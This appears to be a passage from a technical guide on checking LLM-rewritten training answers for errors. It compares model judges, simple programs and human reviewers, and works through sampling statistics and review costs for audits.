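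When a model judge seems to favour its own answers, it may sometimes just be making an ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that judges often pick a wrong answer on hard questions, whoever wrote it. The fair test is to compare how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks an equally poor one from another model.

A judge can also favour a model trained on its own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the results. For each small model, they compared its win rate under the judge whose answers it was trained on with its average win rate under that judge and one other. The score is the difference as a percentage of the average. If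 a model trained on GPT-4o's answers wins 60% of the time under GPT-4o and 40% under Gemini, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

The scores averaged 23.6% and 27.9% for GPT-4o with Gemini, but were close to zero for GPT-4o with Llama. So the bias doesn't appear with every pair of models, and a developer can't predict it from which companies made them. A developer who rewrites answers with one chatbot should still use an unrelated judge to compare the trained models.

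These preferences matter less when the judge must list every claim missing from the rewritten answer than when it decides which answer is better. A person can also verify the list. Still, *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites evidence that small changes to a prompt can shift a model's labels, so it makes sense to test the exact prompt on planted errors first.

Checking the text in a new conversation seems to make little difference. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a model caught 48% of factual errors in a separate session and 50% in the session that had produced the text. For errors that depended on context, it caught 13% and 18%, respectively. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance.

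Reviews of whole scientific papers show how much the choice of judge matters. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest planted errors, while the weakest caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026), built on a small model, caught 27%. It often overlooked numbers that didn't match, and sometimes it noted an error while working but left it out of the final review. A two-line answer is far easier to check than a paper, but in both cases asking the judge for a complete list of differences would guard against it leaving out errors it had noticed.

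### InFi-Check

Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, come closest to testing a judge on rewriting errors. They had models summarise news and encyclopedia articles, and a panel of three models voted on whether the article supported each sentence of the summary. Other models then planted errors, many of which also occur in rewriting. For example, "The company forecast growth" became "The company grew", and "net revenue attributable to the parent company" became "net revenue". Different models did the writing and the checking, though some came from the same families.

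People inspected a sample of this data and recorded faults such as flawed summaries and wrong error labels. The researchers wrote a separate GPT-4.1 prompt for each kind of fault, and the resulting filter caught every fault people had found. This is a good use of a few human readings, but the detection result overstates the filter's sensitivity because the researchers designed the prompts with those faults in mind. They made the filter strict, so it also discarded some sound items.

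Three people then checked 140 items that had passed, of which 120 were supposed to contain an error and 20 were supposed to be clean. Only two items were faulty, but both were among the 20 supposed to be clean. Those are the ones that matter to a developer, because they correspond to the answers that would go into training. Their fault rate was 10%, though with so few items the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

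The filtered items also served as a test for other models. GPT-4o flagged 236 of 264 texts with a planted error (89%) and wrongly flagged 20 of 251 clean ones (8%). Of the 28 errors it missed, 18 were among the 30 texts in which the planted error reversed the order of two events or which one caused the other. A rewriter makes this kind of error when it changes "restart the router, then reset it" to "reset the router, then restart it".

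Errors that models make naturally seem harder to judge than planted ones. GPT-4o's average success rate across faulty and clean texts, with each type weighted equally, was about 91% on the planted errors and about 75% on FRANK, a set of human-labelled errors made by summarising systems. Disagreement among FRANK's labellers may explain part of the gap, but a developer should treat a score on planted errors as optimistic.

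A model judge may also be bad at catching errors that people make. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied corrections to newspaper articles. They found types of error that tests of model errors largely ignore, such as wrong units and, in Japanese, the characters for a different word that sounds the same. An old support archive will contain similar errors.

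### CLEAR: filtering by confidence

An earlier method, CLEAR, uses a model's confidence instead of a grade. To show why, Chen and Mueller (2024) give an example in *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* in which GPT-3.5, rating answers from 1 to 5, scored a right and a wrong answer to the same question 4.0 each.

To score each question-answer pair, CLEAR has the model answer the question several times and measures how well its answers agree with the one in the training set. It combines this with the model's stated confidence in the training answer. The researchers dropped the half of the pairs with the lowest scores and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The fine-tuned model then wrote new answers to all the questions. A new answer replaced the old one if the original model judged it better with a confidence above 0.8, and the researchers then trained again.

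Filtering and correction were tested on three datasets after 20% of the answers in each had been spoiled. On questions about Wikipedia passages, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 64.5% with the spoiled data, 81.5% after filtering and 81.9% after correction. On sorting emails, the corresponding scores were 43.0%, 46.7% and 56.3%, so most of the gain came from correction.

The planted faults were crude, though, such as a random sentence from the passage in place of the answer. Only a fifth of the pairs had planted faults, so discarding half of all pairs removed at least three-eighths of those without planted faults, though the correction step may have recovered some. The method also suits public knowledge better than private facts. If a shop's real deadline is 17 days, the model will keep answering 30 and assign low confidence to the true answer, so a rewriter's false but typical "30 days" would easily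 pass the check.

### What a simple program can compare

A short program can list certain details in the source answer and the rewritten answer and flag any difference. ReAlign's rules for code and exam results worked roughly like this. The program has no taste and never gets tired, but it doesn't understand what it compares:

| Detail | What the program compares | Harmless change it may flag | Harmful change it may miss |
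|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | all figures, after converting units and number words | "a fortnight" for "14 days" | two deadlines that swap places |
| Names | products, drugs and places from a list | "it" for a product's name | the right name in the wrong claim |
| Code | every character | a new line break | a false explanation beside it |
| Negations, conditions and hedges | words such as "not", "unless", "if" and "usually" | "avoid" for "do not use" | a "not" that moves to another clause |
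| Final answers | the result at the end | "0.5" for "1/2" | a wrong result in both versions |

The rewritten shoe policy would fail at once because "usually" and "if" are missing. The sum would pass the final-answer check, but a program that recalculated 7 × 6 would catch the error.

Checks like these can also catch errors that model judges miss, since overlooked numbers were among the main failures in *ProReviewer*. They are most useful for deciding which answers to examine more closely, because automatically rejecting every flagged answer would throw out many good paraphrases.

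### Sensitivity, false alarms and cost

No study has tested people, model judges and programs on the same rewritten answers, so the table has to use results from different tasks. The figures for crowd workers come from Hosking and colleagues and from Jain and colleagues. The figures for the model judge come from Bai and colleagues. The entries for the program are estimates based on how it works.

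| Checker | Errors caught | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker without a source answer | at most about a fifth of factual errors, fewer in assertive text | unknown | £0.30 per answer |
| Crowd worker with web search | 75% to 83% of all verdicts right | included in that figure | 2 to 5 minutes per sentence |
| Model judge with the source text | 89% of planted errors, far fewer of some kinds | 8% | about 1 to 5 US cents per text |
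| Simple program with the source answer | nearly all changed numbers and code, no changes of meaning that keep the same words | often high | almost nothing |

(The model costs are for other models in the same study, from a small specialised one to GPT-5.)

### Do models now check better than hired people?

Models check better than people in many fields. The model in Jain and colleagues' study beat crowd workers at checking general facts in 2025, and models have improved since. A current model also checks school maths better than almost any hired annotator. People's high error rates in judging programs suggest that running tests is more important than human review for checking code. When comparing two short texts, a good model judge that sees both will probably catch more problems than a bored worker paid per item.

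In medicine, law and science, model judges should be compared with experts. A model roughly matched a second physician on the conversations in *JHealthBench-L*, but the strongest systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, from November 2026, missed more than a quarter of the subtlest errors. In these fields, it seems sensible to have a model check every answer and an expert read those it judged with low confidence, plus a random sample of those it passed.

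Models and crowd workers can't verify private facts on their own, such as whether the shop takes back faulty shoes after 30 days. An employee knows the answer or can look it up. Including the written policy in the judge's prompt would solve much of this problem, but somebody has to confirm that the policy is current.

People and models also make different mistakes. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels on comments swayed people's judgement of the comments' logic more than models', and that people and models missed different fallacies. A weaker checker can therefore still help, as people did on the sentences where Jain and colleagues' model was unsure. To know how good a judge is, a developer also needs some answers that a trusted person has checked.

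### A practical review form

A useful form shows the customer's question at the top, with the source answer and the rewritten answer side by side below. According to *Bridging the Gap* (2023), people who see a text in isolation may overrate it because they don't think of better alternatives. The answers can be labelled "earlier version" and "later version", since readers who know that a chatbot wrote one of them may let that affect their judgement.

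The program marks differences in numbers, names, negations, conditions and hedges. Marking every changed word would colour most of the page. The form shouldn't show a model's verdict, at least until the reader has answered, because of the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found. Then it asks:

> 1. Does the later version mean the same as the earlier one? Same / something added / something missing / something changed / can't tell. Copy the words that differ in meaning.
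> 2. Is the later version true, and does it answer the question? Yes / no / don't know. What did you check it against?

Because readers confuse the two questions, different people can answer them: a careful reader for the first and an employee or subject expert for the second. The second reader needs to check the whole answer, because an error carried over from the original appears in both versions and so isn't marked as a change. Pairs marked "can't tell" or "don't know" should go to someone else instead of counting as approved. There is no box for overall quality because those ratings rose with assertiveness in Hosking and colleagues' study.

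The pile should also include some pairs with planted errors, such as a missing exception, a changed deadline or a "may" changed to "will". The results help estimate what share of errors each reader catches and how often they flag sound pairs by mistake. Planted errors won't expose a reader who secretly uses a good chatbot, but they still measure how well the check works. The developer has to remove the pairs with planted errors before training.

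## How many pairs to check: sampling statistics and cost

A developer who knows how well the readers catch errors still has to decide how many pairs they should read. Published datasets offer little guidance. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) covers 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of the papers that involved human annotators, only 18% reported an error rate. Most of these rates came from an audit sample, a set of items that people read to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset. The median sample had 200 items, and no paper justified its sample size statistically.

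### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that a share e of the rewritten answers contain an error. A random pair is then sound with probability 1 − e, and n random pairs are all sound with probability (1 − e)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any error rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

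(The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.)

If all 50 of the rewritten answers that Ibrahim and colleagues checked in the warmth experiment were sound, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. The full set of 3,667 could therefore still have contained about 210 bad answers. It may well have contained none, but a sample of 50 is too small to tell which.

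Tighter bounds require checking many more pairs. A developer needs to check 299 pairs without finding an error to lower the bound to 1%, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%.

### When the sample contains errors

If readers find k errors, the upper bound is the error rate at which a sample would contain k or fewer errors only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} e^i (1-e)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

A spreadsheet or statistics program can solve this for e. These are the bounds for three sample sizes:

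| Errors found | 50 pairs read | 300 pairs read | 1,000 pairs read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 19.9% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend exact calculations of this kind. They warn against the textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, which works badly when errors are rare. For a sample with no errors, the shortcut gives an error rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero, even if the sample contains only a few pairs.

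### Readers who miss errors

The bounds above assume that readers catch every error. If they catch only a share s, the developer has to divide the bound by s. For example, if readers catch half the errors and find none in a sample of 50, the bound is 11.6% instead of 5.8%, or about 430 of the 3,667 answers.

A larger sample doesn't correct for poor checking. The creators of TACRED, a dataset for training models to recognise relationships in text, inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of 6.7%. Other researchers later inspected the whole set and found a rate of 23.9%. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* presents this as a warning about small samples, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since 20 errors in 300 items give an upper bound of about 9.5%. The first checkers probably missed many errors or defined errors more narrowly. If so, checking 3,000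 items the same way would have produced the same underestimate with a smaller margin of error.

Checkers also raise false alarms, particularly when the checker is a model judge. If a is the share of pairs that the judge flags and f is the share of sound pairs that it flags by mistake, then a = se + f(1 − e), and so

$$e = \frac{a - f}{s - f}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, a 1978 method that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge catches 89% of errors and wrongly flags 8% of sound pairs, as GPT-4o did in the test with planted errors. If it flags 12% of a set, the estimated error rate is 0.04/0.81, or 4.9%. But if its false alarm rate on this set is 10%, the estimate drops to 2.5%. When errors are rare, most flags are false alarms, so a small mistake about f changes the estimate a lot.

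Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when this method is worth using. A developer with a fixed number of human readings can use them to measure the judge's accuracy or to estimate the error rate directly. Suppose the judge is right about 95% of bad answers and 95% of good ones, and can check an unlimited number of pairs. By their formula, the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than direct estimation only if the error rate is above about 6%. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is about 17%. Most developers hope for an error rate below both thresholds, so a model judge is usually more useful for finding errors than for estimating how many there are.

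The values of s and f can also change from one set to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The difference s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. Applying one set of values to both models could make the less accurate one look better. Researchers often have to take this risk. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, measured a judge on 164 comparisons of scientific reviews and applied the correction to 65,704, including a type missing from the 164. The paper calls the assumption that the correction carries over plausible but untested. A developer who changes the rewriting prompt should measure the judge again, because the new prompt may cause errors that the judge is worse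 at catching.

### Why the size of the set hardly matters

The formula for a clean sample doesn't include the size of the set. At a given error rate, a random pair is equally likely to be wrong whether the set has 50,000 pairs or 5 million, so 300 clean pairs give a bound of 1.0% in both cases. Size starts to matter when the sample is a large part of the set, because checking it leaves noticeably fewer pairs unread. Even so, 300 clean pairs from a set of 3,000 only lower the bound to 0.9%.

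Reading a fixed percentage of the pairs is therefore a poor rule. Five per cent of a set of 1,000 is 50 pairs, too few to show much, while 5% of a million is 50,000, far more than an estimate needs. However, the number of bad answers does grow with the size of the set. An error rate of 1% means 30 bad answers in 3,000 pairs and 50,000 in 5 million.

The sample has to be random, because the first 300 pairs in a file may all come from the same month or the same shop assistant. Drawing whole conversations is also risky. Answers within a conversation tend to be alike, so 300 answers from 60 conversations usually provide less information than 300 drawn individually.

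### Rare but grave errors

Suppose that 5 answers in a set of 50,000 have lost the warning "do not mix this with bleach". A random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including any of them. A checker would have to read about 22,500 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

An error rate of 0.01% is very low, so this isn't a flaw in the sample. But a lost safety warning raises the error rate by the same amount as a wrong closing time. To find serious errors, the developer needs to check the pairs that are likely to contain them.

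### Sampling by topic and risk

In the earlier example, a shop's set of 50,000 pairs included 500 about faulty goods, and the rewriter damaged 400 of those answers. A random sample of 300 pairs would include about three on that topic and would have a 9% chance of containing none of the damaged answers. Even if the sample contained two or three, the overall error rate would still look low.

Suppose the developer instead draws 30 pairs from the faulty-goods topic and 270 from the rest. About 24 of the 30 will be wrong, so the pattern will be obvious. To estimate the error rate of the whole set, the developer has to weight each topic by its size. Faulty goods make up 1% of the set, so if 80% of those pairs are wrong and all the others are right, the overall error rate is 0.8%. Dividing the 24 errors by the 300 pairs checked would give 8%, which is ten times too high.

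Finding no errors in thirty pairs only shows that a topic's error rate is below about 9.5%. A sample of that size is enough to detect a topic that the prompt has ruined, but not to approve one where mistakes are dangerous. Those topics need larger samples, and if a topic is small, people can read every pair.

### Reading the pairs that machines flag

Suppose programs and model judges flag 800 pairs in a set of 10,000, and readers confirm and repair errors in 300 of them. The readers then check a random 300 of the 9,200 unflagged pairs and find 3 errors. That suggests about 90 errors remain, or as many as 240 at the upper bound of 2.6% on the error rate. The programs and model judges caught roughly 77% of the errors, though the share could be as low as 56%.

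This takes 1,100 readings and repairs 303 errors. Reading 1,100 random pairs would have turned up only about 43.

Only the random sample of unflagged pairs shows what the automated checks missed. The error rate among flagged pairs can't stand in for the rate across the whole set. In this example, 300 errors in 800 flagged pairs is 37.5%, while the true rate for the set is about 4%. TACRED had the same problem, as another team estimated an error rate of around 50% from a smaller, biased selection before the full inspection found 23.9%.

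### Combining many machine verdicts with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a model's verdicts on the whole set and corrects them with a small number of human verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it from older methods in survey sampling. Let m be 1 if the judge flags a pair and 0 if it doesn't, and let h be the human verdict in the same form. With N pairs that only the judge has checked and n random pairs that both have checked, the estimate is

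$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - m_j)$$

The first term is the share of pairs that the judge flags. The second is the average difference between the human and machine verdicts, which corrects for the judge's tendency to flag too much or too little. The 95% interval is

$$\hat{e} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{h-m}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_m}{N}}$$

where the σ² terms are the variances of h − m and of m. Because N is usually huge, the width depends mostly on how often the judge and the readers disagree.

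Suppose a judge flags 4.6% of 50,000 pairs. People read another 500 and find errors in 20. The judge flagged 18 of those 20, along with 3 correct pairs, for a total of 21. That is one too many in 500, or 0.2 points, so the corrected estimate is 4.4%, plus or minus 0.9 points. The human readings alone would give 4.0%, plus or minus 1.7 points. Without the judge, people would have to read about 1,800 pairs to get an equally narrow interval.

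That judge is unusually good, with a false alarm rate of about 0.6%. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of the sound pairs, the margin would be 2.4 points, wider than with human readings alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the judge's verdicts an adjustable weight. At a weight of 0 the verdicts have no effect, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. For the judge with many false alarms, the best weight is about 0.3, which reduces the margin to 1.5 points, slightly narrower than with human readings alone.

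The choice between this method and the Rogan-Gladen correction depends on which pairs people have read. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise for large samples. But Lee and colleagues showed that it gives biased results if the pairs people read have a different error rate from the rest of the set, while the Rogan-Gladen correction does not. Prediction-powered inference is therefore suitable when people have read a random audit sample, and the Rogan-Gladen correction is suitable when the developer has tested the judge on planted errors. Neither is reliable if people miss many errors in the pairs they read, because both methods treat human verdicts as correct.

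### What the reading costs

The best cost figure is the pace of about 47 pairs a day in the CoachLM audit by Liu and colleagues. At that pace, all 52,000 Alpaca pairs would take about 1,100 person-days, roughly five years of work for one person. But that pace includes rewriting and quality control, so reading alone should be much cheaper. No study has timed readers who only compare short rewritten answers with their sources. The last column assumes 200 pairs a day, or nearly two and a half minutes each:

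| Task | Pairs | Person-days at 47 a day | Person-days at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound of 1%, if no errors turn up | 299 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Upper bound of 0.1%, if no errors turn up | 2,995 | 64 | 15 |
| Every answer in the warmth experiment | 3,667 | 79 | 18 |
| Every pair in Alpaca | 52,000 | 1,100 | 260 |

If a set has only a few thousand pairs, reading all of them takes little more time than checking enough to establish an error rate below 0.1%, and it also lets the developer fix the errors. Checking only a sample saves months when the set has 52,000 pairs.

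### A rule for stopping

Before anyone reads a pair, the developer should decide what counts as an error and how high an error rate is acceptable, with a stricter limit for dangerous topics. The work can then go in this order:

1. Rewrite a pilot batch of about 200 pairs that covers every important topic, and read each one beside its source.
2. Count the errors by type. If there are nine lost conditions, three added claims and one changed number, the prompt mainly needs a firmer instruction about conditions.
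3. Fix the prompt and rewrite a new pilot batch from the source answers. The old batch is no longer a fair test, because the developer has adjusted the prompt to suit it.
4. When the pilot results are good enough, rewrite the whole set. Have people read the flagged pairs, a random sample of the others, and extra pairs from risky topics.
5. Accept the set if the upper bounds, corrected for the readers' sensitivity, are within the limits. If errors are concentrated in one topic, read all of that topic or restore its source answers. If they are spread throughout, fix the prompt, rerun and audit again.
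6. After two or three failed audits, stop adjusting the prompt. Either read everything or train on the source answers.

If readers catch only half the errors, the correction in step 5 doubles the number of pairs to check. To establish a 1% bound on the error rate, a developer needs 598 pairs in which readers find no errors, instead of 299.

The limit on failed audits guards against passing by luck. If the true error rate stays at 1%, each audit of 299 pairs has a 5% chance of finding no errors. A developer who makes five changes to the prompt that don't lower the error rate, and audits after each one, has a 23% chance of at least one clean result. A good set can also fail by chance. With an error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, a set would still fail an audit that requires 299 clean pairs almost four times out of five. A good set is more likely to pass if the audit uses a larger sample and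 allows a few errors.

Readers can stop early if a batch is clearly bad. Klie and colleagues adapted acceptance sampling, a manufacturing method for deciding whether to accept a batch without estimating its exact error rate. In the sequential version, readers check one item at a time and stop once the evidence is strong enough. For a dataset with errors in 6.4% of sentences, a plan that treated a 1% error rate as good and 3% as unacceptable required checking 92 sentences on average, compared with 585 for a single fixed sample. For another dataset, with an error rate of 2%, the average was 462, because a rate between the two limits takes longer to judge.

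### When to read everything

One way to decide is to work out the cost of each error found. Readers check 1/(es) pairs on average to catch one error, where e is the error rate and s is the share of errors they catch. If the error rate is 1% and readers catch half the errors, that is 200 pairs, or about one person-day at the faster pace. Few shops would pay a day's wages to correct one answer about opening hours, but a hospital would gladly pay that, even at an expert's rates, to correct one wrong dose.

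Full expert review is therefore justified when a single bad answer could injure someone or make them lose a legal right, and when the trained model is likely to repeat it unchecked. It is also justified for small sets and for any topic that has failed its audit. It doesn't guarantee a clean set, though. If 1% of 50,000 pairs contain errors and reviewers catch half of them, about 250 bad pairs remain. A second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first one missed. For the most dangerous topics, leaving sound source answers as they are is cheaper and safer than rewriting them and checking the results, however thoroughly.

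Checking a sample is enough when mistakes are easy to correct and people have checked each important topic separately. A sample would be enough for most of the shop's archive, but not for its answers about faulty goods or bleach.
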